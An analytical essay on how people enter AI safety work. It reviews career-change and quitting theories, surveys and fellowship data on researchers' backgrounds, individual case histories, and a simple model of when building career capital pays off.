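Herminia Ibarra, a scholar of organisational behaviour, studied managers and professionals who had changed careers in mid-life or were trying to. In *Working Identity* (2003), she argued that people in mid-career can't discover by reflection alone whether they would like to be, say, a policy researcher, and have to try some policy research to find out. This contradicts the usual advice to work out what you want before pursuing it.

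In Ibarra's account, people begin with small experiments, such as an evening project, a course or unpaid advice to a friend's organisation. Through these they meet people who do the new work and treat them as plausible colleagues. They gradually build a story that connects their old career with the new one, and they commit only after that. The process often takes years, during which they may feel they belong to neither occupation. She found that the big turning point, if there was one, tended to come late.

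Someone who says "I saw the new model and resigned" may therefore be describing the last event in a long process. To find out, an interviewer would have to ask what the person had read, attended and worked on in the previous two years, and preferably check the dates against emails or course records.

Ibarra's account overlaps with the standard sequence of stages in AI safety, because introductory courses and fellowships both let people try the work without a permanent commitment. People who stop count as losses in a staged funnel, but if Ibarra is right, some of them have learned before committing much that the work doesn't suit them.

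### The unfolding model of quitting

Until the 1990s most researchers thought of quitting as a gradual process. In William Mobley's 1977 model, employees become dissatisfied, think about leaving, look for other jobs and resign when they find a better one. Osiwalska (2026) credits Thomas Lee and Terence Mitchell with challenging the assumption that dissatisfaction must come first. *An Alternative Approach* (Lee and Mitchell, 1994) proposed that people quit along several distinct paths. Mobley's sequence was one of them, and most of the others began with a shock.

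In this "unfolding model", a shock is any distinct event that makes an employee think seriously about leaving. It can be welcome or unwelcome, and expected or unexpected. A script is a ready-made plan for responding to a shock. An image violation is a clash between the job and the person's values, goals or ways of reaching those goals. The idea comes from image theory, in which people quickly reject options that clash with what they already believe and want, rather than calculating the value of every option.

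The later version of the model has five paths. An invented software engineer at a bank could leave for AI safety by any of them:

- Path 1, shock and script: she decided years ago to retrain if she ever had two years' savings. A bonus takes her past that sum, and she resigns without looking for a job.
- Path 2, shock and image violation: the bank asks her to build a system that she considers dangerous. She resigns that week with nothing else arranged.
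- Path 3, shock followed by a search: a former colleague writes to her from a safety institute. Her present work begins to look pointless, so she compares several jobs and leaves once she has an offer.
- Path 4a, no shock and no search: her interest fades over several years until she leaves with nothing arranged.
- Path 4b, no shock but a search: her interest fades in the same way, and she looks around and leaves with an offer.

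*Shocks as causes of turnover* (Holtom, Mitchell and colleagues, 2005) seems to provide the strongest evidence for shocks. Among more than 1,200 people who had left jobs, a shock was more often the immediate cause than accumulated dissatisfaction. *Integrating the Unfolding Model and Job Embeddedness Model* (Holtom and Inderrieden, 2006) reports that a shock was the immediate cause for over 60%, and that the most common shock was an unsolicited job offer.

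Holtom and Inderrieden then analysed another sample, drawn from people who had registered for a business-school entrance test in 1990 and 1991. Of 1,898 who had gone on to business school and were working full time in 1994, 819 had left their employers voluntarily by 1998. Four judges read each leaver's stated reason and found a shock in 475 cases (58%). Most of these shocks were expected (about 80%) and most were positive (76%), as a promising offer might be.

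The judges' rules weaken the result. They counted a job offer as a shock even when the person had applied for the job. Someone who applies elsewhere has usually already thought about leaving, so the offer can't have started the process. They also assumed that a change of career or industry was deliberate and involved no shock, so the result can't show whether shocks prompt people to move into AI safety from other fields.

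The researchers also couldn't find out how many of the 1,079 people who stayed had experienced shocks. Without that number, we can't conclude from the 58% that shocks make people leave, just as we can't conclude from successful entrants' savings that savings help.

The study is more informative about what keeps people in their jobs. Job embeddedness measures how well people fit their job and community, how many ties they have there and what they would give up by leaving. It averaged 2.18 among people who stayed, 2.11 among those who left after a shock and 1.98 among those who left without one. The differences are small, and embeddedness accounted for under 3% of the variation in who left. Still, the order fits the idea that well-settled people need a stronger push to leave. If so, late-career entrants, who usually have more to give up, should report shocks more often than people in their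 twenties.

*Mapping the decision to quit* (Morrell, Loan-Clarke and colleagues, 2006) reports an independent test of the model, based on a survey of nurses who had left eight British hospital trusts. The survey drew 352 usable replies, a response rate of 31%. Of these nurses, 81 (23%) fitted none of the five paths, whereas an earlier test by Lee, Mitchell and colleagues had classified 92.6% of 229 American accountants. Counting both classified and unclassified cases, 156 of the 352 nurses (44%) reported a shock, though the survey did not ask about unsolicited offers, which are rare in nursing.

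The model did worst with people who had dependants or whose employer could have done nothing to keep them. One nurse had loved the job and left only because "I missed the sea." The questionnaire asked about personal goals, but people seem to have taken this to mean goals at work, so it missed moves made for a spouse, a child or a place. Inkson's objection about family therefore applies here too. Part of the model held up. After first thinking about leaving, nurses on path 3 decided faster than those on path 4b, but they were no quicker to leave once they had decided.

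The worst result came from information technology, the occupation closest to many entrants' backgrounds. A test by Fred Niederman and colleagues classified only 12% of people who had left IT jobs. *A necessary clarification of the unfolding model of voluntary turnover* attributes the low figure to unclear rules for sorting people into paths. That may be right, but unclear rules would also cast some doubt on the 92.6% for accountants.

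Maertz and Campion, in *Profiles in Quitting* (2004), doubted that "shock" and "no shock" are separate categories, because something must prompt every decision, even if it is only a memory or a bad day, and several small events may add up. They sorted 159 leavers by simpler questions, such as whether the person had another job offer and whether they had planned to leave at a certain time. People who left without an offer had stronger negative feelings about their employer. Kulik, Treuren and Bordia's *Shocks and final straws* complicates the distinction further. Some of the events that leavers described in its exit interviews were final straws, which confirmed an existing wish to go. This agrees with the late turning points that Ibarra described.

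University of Washington Magazine's *2 UW professors changed the way we look at workplace turnover* explains that Lee and Mitchell concentrated on nurses and accountants because people in those jobs can leave whenever they like and find work elsewhere. AI safety has far fewer openings. An engineer who has already decided to move may wait a year for an offer, and her move will then look slow in the records even if she decided abruptly.

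### The career-shocks framework

The unfolding model covers events only up to the point when someone leaves a job. Akkermans and colleagues extended the idea of shocks to whole careers, including changes that involve no resignation. A career shock need only be partly caused by something outside the person's control, so even a planned birth can count, because the parents can't control all its effects.

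The framework draws on several theories, which together suggest a sequence. A person notices an event because it is new to them, breaks with routine and bears on something important. They react emotionally, then ask whether their present plans will still get them to their goals and whether those are still the right goals. If not, they look for alternatives. Whether they can act on them depends on resources such as confidence, skills that employers want and, presumably, savings. Many people stop partway, so a shock need not lead to a change.

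Akkermans and colleagues list features that should affect the outcome: how often such events happen, how predictable and controllable they are, whether they feel good or bad, how long they last and where they come from. Predictability is different from control, since an employee may see a layoff coming for months without being able to prevent it. Whether an event feels good is also separate from its effect on a career. For example, a parent may be delighted to have twins and still miss a promotion because of it.

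The evidence for the framework is thinner than for the model of quitting. Andreas Hirschi found in 2010 that most of the young adults he studied had experienced a chance event as they moved from school to work. In 2013 Scott Seibert and colleagues found that employees were more likely to go on to graduate study after a mentor suddenly left, but less likely to after a bad organisational change, though both events were unwelcome. Theorists were still working out the framework in 2025, when Akkermans, Fugate and colleagues held a symposium on it, *Exploring New Directions for Theorizing About Career Shocks*.

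The effect of a capability shock could depend heavily on how many came before it. People may get used to a kind of event, or ignore several until one more takes them past a threshold. Akkermans and colleagues cite a study in which each new spell of unemployment lowered people's life satisfaction further, while a second divorce did less damage than the first. If people get used to advances in AI, fewer will move into safety work after each new model, but if the effects accumulate, a later advance may move people who didn't respond to earlier ones.

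The definition is also partly circular, a problem Morrell and colleagues noticed in the unfolding model. If an event counts as a shock only when it makes someone reconsider, then shocks cause reconsideration by definition. They addressed this by listing the events first and measuring people's reactions separately. The release of an AI model suits this approach well because its date doesn't depend on whether anyone reacted to it.

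### What each theory predicts for AI safety

Researchers developed these theories with other groups in mind, including counselling clients, nurses, accountants and business graduates. No published study seems to have tested any of them on people entering AI safety. The predictions below are inferences from each theory's mechanism, and several could be true at once.

| Theory | What one would expect to see among entrants if it held | What would count against it |
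|---|---|---|
| Super's life stages | Most choose the field by their mid-twenties; older entrants explore before they settle | Many older entrants commit at once, with no period of exploration |
| Boundaryless career | People with portable skills and outside contacts move sideways and keep their rank | Such people enter no more often than others, or have to start again as juniors |
| Protean career | People whose work conflicts with their values move, even at a cost in pay or status | Values measured before the move don't predict who moves |
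| Weak ties | Jobs come through acquaintances more often than through close friends | Extra acquaintances in the field make no difference to who gets in |
| Planned happenstance | Unplanned meetings start many routes, and curious, persistent people make more of them | People who tried and failed had the same traits and as many chance meetings |
| Chaos theory of careers | Small events have large effects, and early forecasts of who will enter do badly | Facts known at 22 reliably predict who is in the field at 45 |
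| Working identity | Side projects and new contacts come before commitment, often by years | Most entrants commit first and try the work afterwards |
| Unfolding model | Entrants leave their old jobs by distinct paths; those who had a shock decide faster, and well-settled people need one more often | Few entrants fit any path, or people who stayed had just as many shocks |
| Career shocks | Moves cluster after surprising events, mostly among people with the resources to act | Entry rates stay the same after events that surprised many people |

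## What surveys and collected biographies show about researchers' backgrounds

Testing these predictions first requires knowing what people in AI safety did before they entered the field. Several groups have interviewed or surveyed parts of the field, but mostly to learn which recruiting efforts had worked or what researchers believe. Few recorded earlier careers in any detail.

### Eleven interviews from 2022

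In 2022 an interviewer on a project for Nonlinear, an organisation with ties to effective altruism, talked to eleven people from a variety of organisations and subfields about how they had got into AI safety. The interviewer acknowledged that they weren't a random sample and warned readers about survivorship bias. One of the eleven, Vael Gates, didn't want to be counted as an AI safety researcher.

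All eleven had studied at least one STEM subject at university, most often computer science or maths. Three had left PhD programmes, though the short published biographies identify only two of them, Justin Shovelain and William Saunders. Almost all the others had a PhD or were working on one. Such a high proportion may have been unusual even then, since a reader who looked up Redwood Research's research staff found that only one in eight had started a PhD.

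All eleven interviewees were at least familiar with effective altruism or with the rationalist community, which grew up around the website LessWrong and took an early interest in AI risk. Most were active in one or the other. The interviewer published the results on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and may have found the interviewees through the same circles, so this doesn't show that everyone in the field had such ties.

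The table below codes the eleven biographies as they stood in 2022. "First exposure" means the earliest contact with AI risk, effective altruism or rationalist writing that a biography mentions. It counts as "before" if it came before the person's first full-time job or PhD. "Programme" covers any fellowship, internship or workshop at a safety organisation. "Change of direction" covers any move to a different job, degree or research subject.

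MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and FHI was Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

| Person | First exposure | Earlier field | Programme | Change of direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | Before | Data science (five years) | MIRI summer fellowship | Left a start-up to study agency |
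| Alex Turner | Before | AI, unrelated to safety | CHAI internship | Changed PhD topic and supervisor |
| Vael Gates | During PhD | Psychology, neuroscience | None mentioned | Combined AI safety with social science |
| Justin Shovelain | Before | Computer science, maths, physics | Singularity Institute fellowship | Left PhD; later moved from technical work to strategy |
| William Saunders | Before | Google (18 months) | MIRI summer fellowship, FHI internship | Left Google, and later a PhD |
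| Ondrej Bajgar | Before | Machine learning at IBM | FHI research scholars programme | Left IBM |
| Dan Hendrycks | Before | Computer science | None mentioned | Chose AI over financial trading as a student |
| Ethan Perez | Before | Computer science, software engineering | None mentioned | Moved towards safety during PhD |
| Stephen Casper | Before | Biology, bioinformatics | CHAI internship | Switched to statistics and machine learning as a student |
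| Scott Emmons | Before | Network science, computer science | None mentioned | Narrowed a general interest in research to safety |
| Ramana Kumar | Unclear | Formal verification of software | MIRI workshop | Joined DeepMind's safety team |

By this rule, nine of the eleven encountered the ideas before their first job or PhD. If only contact with arguments about AI risk itself counted, the number would fall to five, because Turner and Perez would move to "during PhD" and the biographies of Saunders and Hendrycks are too vague to place them.

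No biography mentions an introductory course, so none of the eleven people fits the standard sequence. Only Casper fits a looser version, which drops the course, accepts a PhD place as the last step and requires only that the programme came before any other job or PhD. Shovelain would also fit if his unfinished PhD was part of the same plan, but his biography doesn't give its subject.

A one-paragraph biography can easily omit a course, but some of these people couldn't have taken one. Shovelain began reading about AI risk in about 2003 and Kumar in 2008, years before anyone ran introductory courses on it, so there was no standard sequence for them to bypass.

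The eleven routes are irregular, but the people who took them were fairly young, not late in their careers. The longest earlier job whose length is given is Wentworth's five years in data science, which puts him at the lower edge of mid-career entry.

Bajgar's account fits Herminia Ibarra's picture of slow career change better than the idea of a sudden shock. He read a popular article about AI as a student, taught himself machine learning and took a job at IBM. While there, he attended the big AI conferences and gradually came to worry that nobody was paying attention to AI's long-term effects. Reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2017 was a clearer turning point for Turner, but he still studied maths independently and got to know safety researchers before joining a programme the following year.

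For *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya Bergal asked people who had started within the previous five years how they came to the field. Adam Kaufman followed almost exactly the standard route. He joined an introductory reading group at Harvard, did MATS at Redwood Research and stayed on to work there. Catherine Brewer went from a student group at Oxford through two fellowships to a grantmaking job. Marius Hobbhahn took longer. Someone gave him *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and he studied cognitive science and machine learning for years before he joined MATS in 2023 and founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception.

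Comparing the two sets suggests that the standard sequence became more common once there were programmes to go through. The evidence is weak, because Bergal says she picked the cases herself, and she was arguing that such programmes work.

### Surveys of working researchers

In early 2024 the software company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop write in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that they recruited virtually all of them through a post on LessWrong. The company promised to donate $40 to AI safety organisations for each eligible respondent.

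Most of the survey's questions were about personality, moral values and opinions on research. The few results on background show that a majority of respondents were under 30, men outnumbered women by about nine to one, and only about 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more. Yet 18% said they were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation.

Berg and colleagues don't report earlier occupations or routes into the field, so age is the best clue to late-career entry. A person who starts work at 22 doesn't reach fifteen years' experience until 37. Most of the sample was under 30, so late-career entrants must have been a minority. The published summary doesn't give their exact share, but the company also released the anonymised answers, which anyone can check.

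The figure for time in the field is less useful, because someone with one year in alignment might be 23 or 53. Recruitment is a bigger problem, because a professor or hospital administrator who moved into safety without reading LessWrong would probably not have seen the survey.

Respondents did seem open to outsiders, as more than 55% agreed that alignment should draw on more disciplines. But we can't infer from this opinion how many people from other disciplines had already joined the field.

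*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) used a different recruiting method and reached a very different group of researchers. It surveyed 93 people in AI safety and ethics, mainly through a conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI. To qualify, respondents only had to consider their own work relevant, but among conference attendees, the team contacted only those with, for instance, a published paper or a senior post. About 71% of respondents were in academia, 68% had a PhD or were working on one, and only 32 of the 93 worked mainly on technical questions.

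In Bo and colleagues' sample, 85% had at least two years' experience, against about 40% in AE Studio's. Part of that gap comes from the wording of the question. Bo and colleagues asked about years of research on "AI or AI-related topics", but they report the answers as experience in safety and ethics. A professor with nine years in machine learning and one in safety could truthfully have answered "ten", so the answers don't show who moved into safety from another area of AI.

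### When people first heard of the ideas

Between September and November 2020, the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, surveyed about 200 people on how they got involved in their work. Most were doing or considering "longtermist" work, which aims to improve the far future and includes AI safety. The survey was by invitation only, and most invitations went to people whom the funder or its advisers already knew.

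Open Philanthropy found that 68% of the respondents had studied a STEM subject, 39% had a doctorate or were working on one, and 61% had attended one of the world's top 15 universities. Open Philanthropy chose whom to invite, so these percentages partly reflect the kind of person its advisers noticed.

Respondents first came across effective altruism or related ideas at a median age of 20, and 27% had done so by 18. The median year was 2015. In 79 of 217 cases (36%), Open Philanthropy judged that a friend, partner or other personal contact played some part in the introduction. No single person introduced more than two of the respondents.

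These are the ages at which respondents first heard of an idea, so they don't show that people enter AI safety young. Someone who read about effective altruism at 20, worked as an engineer and moved into AI safety at 36 would appear in the data as a 20-year-old. Respondents had typically taken two to four years to come to the advisers' attention, so people who switched quickly, just before the survey, had little chance of being invited.

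Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* covered the wider effective altruism movement. Respondents most often first heard of the movement through personal contacts (16.3%), followed by 80,000 Hours (12.8%). When asked what had been important for getting them involved, 50.7% cited 80,000 Hours. Surveys about AI safety could likewise give very different pictures of the same people, depending on whether they ask where people first heard of the field or what got them into it.

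People's first source also varies with the year they got involved. Rethink Priorities found that podcasts were the first source for 15.2% of respondents who got involved in 2020, but for only about 7% of all respondents. Open Philanthropy found a figure of about 2% among the people it surveyed, and attributed this to having few recent arrivals in its sample.

In Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, a quarter of respondents named a university group, but few counted the middle steps of the standard sequence among their main influences. Of 329 respondents, 37 listed the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, among their top four influences. Six listed MATS, and five listed the online version of AI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course.

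Bergal points out that the answers mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, when many of today's courses and fellowships were new, so they shouldn't be read as a judgement of those programmes as they are now. She also thinks newcomers now more often come to AI safety directly, whereas before 2023 many more came through effective altruism. The sample is also skewed, because her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through field-building organisations. People answering a funder's questions may also have had its grantees in mind.

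### What fellowship records show about earlier careers

Fellowships also take people who aren't students. In the winter of 2023–24, 48% of the 63 MATS scholars were studying for a degree, so about 33 were not. In a MATS survey of alumni from its first four programmes, 40% had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 40% a master's and 20% a PhD. One respondent had left a job as a machine-learning engineer and thought staying might have made them a better engineer.

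These figures don't include years of earlier work. A fellow who isn't a student might have just graduated or might have spent twelve years at a bank, and someone with a PhD may have finished it one year ago or twenty years ago.

The largest collection of fellowship histories is *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* by Christopher Clay, a critic of research-heavy recruitment. He reviewed the LinkedIn profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships that he thought could lead straight to a job. He included only people who listed the fellowship on their profile, probably a third to a half of all alumni.

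Of the 647 people, 80 (12.4%) had done an earlier fellowship and 72 (11.1%) did a later one. Clay counts 139 people with at least one other fellowship, so 13 must have done both.

Clay thought it inefficient that over 10% went on to another fellowship. A commenter disagreed, arguing that a fellowship is mentoring plus money for a career change, and that some people need three months of it and others six. The data aren't enough to settle the disagreement, because nobody knows whether the repeat fellows could have found jobs after their first fellowship.

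The fellowships seem to form a loose progression. At ERA, which Clay considers as competitive as most of the others, 20.2% of fellows did another fellowship afterwards and 9.5% had done one before. At MATS, 6.9% did another afterwards and 15.1% had done one before.

Clay also concluded that the programmes mostly recruit from outside the standard stream, since so few people had done an earlier fellowship, but that doesn't follow. Someone who takes an introductory course, does one fellowship and gets a job has followed the standard sequence and has no earlier fellowship to report. Clay notes that people often leave junior programmes off their profiles, which also lowers the 12.4%.

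His preliminary finding is that about 80% of the alumni still worked in AI safety, but he relied on AI tools and quick personal judgements, without formally defining AI safety work, and calls the result directional. Alumni who left for other fields, such as banking, also have less reason to keep a safety fellowship on their profiles, so the true figure is probably lower.

LinkedIn profiles usually contain dated job histories, so this dataset could easily show how many fellows had worked for five or fifteen years before their fellowship. It would miss late-career entrants who never did a fellowship. Clay hasn't done this analysis, but he lists fellows' academic backgrounds and levels of experience among the questions the data could answer, and he offers access on request.

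### Why the figures don't add up to a portrait of the field

The proportion with doctorates shows how much these samples differ.

| Sample | People | Recruitment | PhD held or under way | Evidence on earlier careers or route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, 2022 | 11 | Interviewer's choice | Nearly all, apart from three who left | A paragraph on each person |
| Berg and colleagues, 2024 | About 125 | A post on LessWrong | Not reported | None reported |
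| Open Philanthropy, 2020 | About 200 | Invitation | 39% | First contact with the ideas; education |
| MATS alumni, 2024 | 72 | Alumni of four programmes | 20% (held only) | Highest degree |
| Bo and colleagues, 2026 | 93 | Mainly one conference | 68% | Years of AI research |
| Clay | 647 | LinkedIn profiles | Not reported | Other fellowships |

Much of the variation comes from differences in whom the surveys included. AE Studio sought alignment researchers, Bo's team accepted specialists in ethics and law, and Open Philanthropy included people who worked on other risks or had not yet started. A professor of AI fairness or an undergraduate who runs a student group would count in some of these surveys but not others.

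Most of the samples also come from one network. LessWrong, MATS and Open Philanthropy's list of contacts overlap heavily, so the surveys showing that people in AI safety know about effective altruism are not fully independent evidence. Bo's conference sample included people outside that network, but it left out most people at companies, and only 7.5% of the sample worked at one.

Pooling the surveys would make this worse. Suppose that 40% of the field are side entrants, and that they are half as likely as everyone else to see and answer a forum post. They will then make up only 25% of the respondents:

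(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.25

A second survey through the same forum would find about 25% again. Combining the two would narrow the margin of error without correcting the bias from sampling only that forum.

The samples also mix people who had different routes open to them. There were no introductory courses for someone who entered in 2008, but someone who entered in 2025 could choose among several. Counting both as side entrants would confuse how people entered the field early on with how they enter it now.

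No published source gives the share of people in the field in 2026 who arrived by side entry. None of these surveys included a question about which stages people went through and in what order, and no one has asked a representative sample of the field.

Estimating the share from a random sample is difficult because it requires a list of the people in the field, and McAleese's list of organisations tends to miss independent researchers and part-time academics. The sample size needed is achievable. If the field has between 1,100 and 2,200 people, a random sample of about 330 would be enough to estimate the share to within five percentage points at the 95% confidence level, and Coefficient Giving got 329 responses in 2023.

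## Case histories: moves from industry and other sciences, and returns after leaving

A single career can disprove the claim that nobody enters AI safety by a certain route. If someone joined a leading safety team without a doctorate, that team didn't require one at the time. But one case can't show how often the route works. A first-person account is also evidence of why the person made the move, though people's memories change with how things turned out and who is asking.

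Alex Irpan, Adam Shai, Catherine Olsson, Daniel Ziegler and Geoffrey Irving have all described their moves in public, and all five got in.

### From robots to safety inside one company

In 2024 Irpan moved from Google DeepMind's robotics team to its safety team. He had worked on robotics for eight years, longer than any of his last three managers, and felt he needed a change. He had first thought of moving three years earlier, but then his puzzle team won the MIT Mystery Hunt, whose winners have to write the next one. Writing the hunt and recovering from it took up 2022 and much of 2023, so the date of his move isn't good evidence that the release of a particular AI model prompted it.

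His research interests had also drifted. He had always cared more about how an agent chooses its actions than about the robot's hardware. His favourite method was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, but robotics researchers had increasingly turned to methods that copy human demonstrations. Software agents built on language models had begun to seem feasible, and he expected them to work before general-purpose robots did.

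The risk itself also mattered to Irpan. He once worked through a list of questions about how AI might go catastrophically wrong and estimated the probability at around 2%, which he thought high enough to deserve attention. He also says he wasn't calculating his impact and simply found the problem interesting. Protean career theory, in which values drive career changes, fits only part of his account.

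Irpan had known about AI safety since the early 2010s. He enjoyed the mathematics but doubted that any of it would matter. Anyone using a staged funnel to track him would have counted him as lost for about ten years. The change was largely in the field, which had started to do the kind of experimental work he was good at.

A colleague of Irpan's who stayed in robotics argued that research rewards specialists, so leaving would throw away an advantage. Irpan replied that other kinds of AI would soon run into the problems roboticists already face. He looked for projects where his experience would help while he caught up on the rest, and he had enough of a safety net to risk failing. He warned that the move might not be permanent and that he would reconsider if interest in AI collapsed.

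### From rat brains to language models

Adam Shai had spent more than a decade trying to become a professor of neuroscience. As a postdoctoral researcher, he trained rats to perform tasks, recorded their brain activity and tried to work out how it produced their behaviour. He told Mahalingam (2025), in *Understanding intelligence*, that he had left because ChatGPT stunned him. He studied the transformer, the type of neural network behind it, and couldn't see how that design would lead to ChatGPT's behaviour. His intuitions about intelligence seemed wrong, and he worried about what this kind of intelligence would do to society.

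That sounds like a textbook capability shock, although Shai left neuroscience about a year after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the decision wasn't especially quick. His earlier account, *Some personal reflections on the last year, and some thoughts for next*, written around New Year 2025, dwells on how hard it was to stop thinking of himself as a neuroscientist, and on whether he could succeed in a new field and support his family. It doesn't mention ChatGPT as the trigger. The two accounts are compatible, but a researcher who had only one of them might classify the move differently.

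Shai's work in AI safety drew on computational mechanics, a branch of physics concerned with which features of the past help to predict the future. He had read about it about ten years earlier and had tried several times to apply it to brain data, without success. Someone he met in AI safety suggested that it might be useful there. He and the theoretical physicist Paul Riechers then found that a transformer trained on simple patterns keeps track of what might come next, and that it does so in a fractal arrangement the theory had predicted.

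PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, supported him during the change. In 2024 he and Riechers founded the research organisation Simplex. He had to learn to raise money, which was harder and slower than he expected.

Shai wishes he had moved earlier, as the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda had urged him to, though that is easier to wish once the move has worked. A reader who had left neuroscience for AI in 2015 replied that the move had been hard for them too, partly because they struggled to explain it to people they knew. They still hope to return to neuroscience one day.

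Shai also reports that every new AI capability still shocks him. Some research on career shocks suggests that people get used to such events, but he evidently hasn't, though he is only one person.

### Two people who left their PhDs

*PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) is a long interview with Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler, who had both left doctoral programmes and worked at OpenAI. Olsson had studied computer science and brain science at MIT, then spent three years on a PhD in computational neuroscience at New York University. She was unhappy there for a long time without knowing why, and eventually decided that she didn't need to know why in order to leave. Looking back, she blames solitary work, slow feedback and the lack of a specific goal.

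She expected to do data science at a company she didn't care about. Then she got in touch with Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, whom she knew slightly from MIT, and learned that OpenAI was hiring software engineers. She had gone into machine learning partly for prestige and pay, but she also had friends who worried about AI's long-term effects and was curious what people at OpenAI thought. She noticed only after she arrived how few people were thinking seriously about the long term, and she began to steer her career in that direction. By 2018 she was at Google Brain, working on inputs that fool machine-learning systems.

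Olsson took the job first and developed much of her interest in safety at work, whereas people in a staged funnel become concerned about AI before they look for a job. Her knowledge of computer science carried over to the job.

Ziegler became interested in AI safety before training in machine learning, which is the more usual order. He came to safety through effective altruism while studying computer science at MIT, then decided to do a PhD in machine learning. Stanford admitted him even though he had almost no experience of the subject. He went on leave after two weeks. He had a lot of catching up to do and no research idea of his own that he thought would make much difference. A medical scare, which turned out to be a false alarm, made him reconsider. It was a career shock, but he already had doubts, so it may only have prompted a decision he was close to making.

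After a couple of months of small projects, he spent about six weeks preparing to apply to OpenAI. He and a housemate took a list of about fifty important papers on deep reinforcement learning, read one or two a day and picked a handful to reproduce. He sometimes programmed for twelve hours a day. He filled gaps in his statistics and linear algebra as he found them. OpenAI and MIRI both offered him jobs.

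People often cite Ziegler's six weeks, but he also had years of computer science behind him. According to METR's *Daniel Ziegler*, he had researched formal verification (proving that software does what it should) as an undergraduate and master's student at MIT. The timing also helped, because OpenAI's safety team then had about six people and was about to advertise for a software engineer who needed no background in machine learning. Olsson was careful to say that the path might be short "at least right now, in 2018". Reproducing papers would probably impress an employer less now that AI coding agents can do much of it.

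Ziegler stayed in the field. He spent three years at OpenAI and two at Redwood Research, then led research on AI agents at METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. He has since left METR, but his dblp publication list, *Daniel M. Ziegler*, shows him as a co-author in 2025.

### Film studios, AI companies and a government institute

Geoffrey Irving has a doctorate in computer science from Stanford and screen credits on *Ratatouille*, *WALL•E*, *Up* and *Tintin*. According to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*, he worked on computational physics and geometry at Pixar, Weta Digital and two other companies before leading a Google Brain project on proving theorems with neural networks. He also cofounded a start-up that corrected programmers' code as they typed (Future of Life Institute, *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*, 2019). By 2019 he was on OpenAI's safety team. *Ratatouille*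 came out in 2007, so he was probably mid-career when he moved into AI safety.

In online comments, Irving says he began safety work before reading *Superintelligence*. He already knew about MIRI but didn't like its approach. He thinks he brought a better feel for numerical algorithms, and so for how a method behaves when every step contains a small error. This plausibly carried over from computer graphics, where programs constantly have to handle rounding errors. He learned a lot about safety from colleagues he started working with at about the same time.

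After OpenAI, Irving led a safety team at DeepMind, which he left in December 2023. In April 2024 he started at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), his first government job after ten years in AI. He argues in *Why I joined AISI* that coordination is important and has too few resources. He had also seen capabilities advance faster than safety during his time in industry, which TIME puts at eight years. He doesn't attribute the move to any single event.

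He expected the government job to take him away from technical safety research. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he calls the reasoning behind this expectation "a bad take". While at DeepMind, he had believed that most of the safety research he would want to do belonged inside an AI company, where researchers have the best access to advanced models. He now thinks company researchers pursue too narrow a range of ideas because they influence one another and lean toward work that suits their position.

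Some of that disagreement is old. Irving told 80,000 Hours that in 2018 or 2019 he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, used OpenAI's blackboards to sketch their different views on whether a model's good behaviour would persist as it became more capable. Irving was less confident than Amodei that it would, and still is.

Irving's latest move was a return to the San Francisco Bay Area, which he says he made for family reasons. There he cofounded Resolution, a nonprofit that combines mathematical theory with experiments, and became its chief scientist. The unfolding model of quitting would explain this move poorly because it doesn't account well for family reasons. A researcher who looked only at Irving's views on AI would also get the cause wrong.

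Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and plans to hire experienced researchers. It doesn't currently intend to take people who need a lot of mentoring, and its founders admit this may reduce opportunities for them. A senior mathematician from another field may find it easier to get hired there than a talented 23-year-old.

### Building career capital or starting at once

Someone who could start safety work today might still do better to spend a few years building career capital elsewhere. In its guide to technical research, 80,000 Hours advises many future empirical researchers to become strong software engineers first, usually at a big technology company or a promising start-up. It suggests that leading AI companies are the best places to learn machine-learning engineering. It also thinks that how well a PhD suits someone matters more than when powerful AI arrives. A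 doctoral student can do useful research during the degree and can drop out if time is short.

Olsson and Ziegler argue for starting at once. Olsson says that someone with a concrete plan learns whether it works much sooner than someone with a vague one. She recommends small steps, such as taking a statistics class or doing some data science in one's current job, while Ziegler favours going straight to the work and learning whatever it requires. Anyone who changes fields also needs time to rebuild expertise, which Irpan gives as another reason to start soon.

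A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Let T be the number of useful years a person has left, perhaps because AI systems will then do the work. Let d be the number of years spent building career capital. A person who starts now and does one unit of work a year produces T units. Someone who waits has only T − d years, so to break even they must produce, each year:

p = T / (T − d)

| Years spent building (d) | T = 20 | T = 10 | T = 5 |
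|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.18 | 1.43 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 1.43 | 2.5 | Never |

If someone has ten useful years left, spending three of them on preparation is worthwhile only if it makes them more than about 1.4 times as productive. That seems achievable for a student who learns to program well. With five years left, they would have to become more than 2.5 times as productive, which is much harder. A six-year PhD would then be worthwhile only if the student did useful work before finishing.

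The formula leaves out such work. If each year of building is worth half a year of safety work, the break-even for three years falls from 2.5 to 1.75 when T is 5, and from 1.43 to about 1.2 when T is 10. Learning on the job raises the break-even. If a person who starts now would improve enough to average 1.3 units a year, the break-even at T = 10 rises to about 1.9.

The timing of the work also matters. At the Center for AI Safety's discount rate of 20% a year, the break-even for three years of preparation at T = 10 rises from 1.43 to 2.2. Uncertainty about T lowers the break-even slightly. If T is equally likely to be 2 or 18, the average is still 10, but the break-even without discounting drops from 1.43 to 1.33 because the person who waits loses only two years in the short case. This supports 80,000 Hours' view that uncertainty reduces the expected loss from delay, provided that work in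 the short case isn't unusually valuable.

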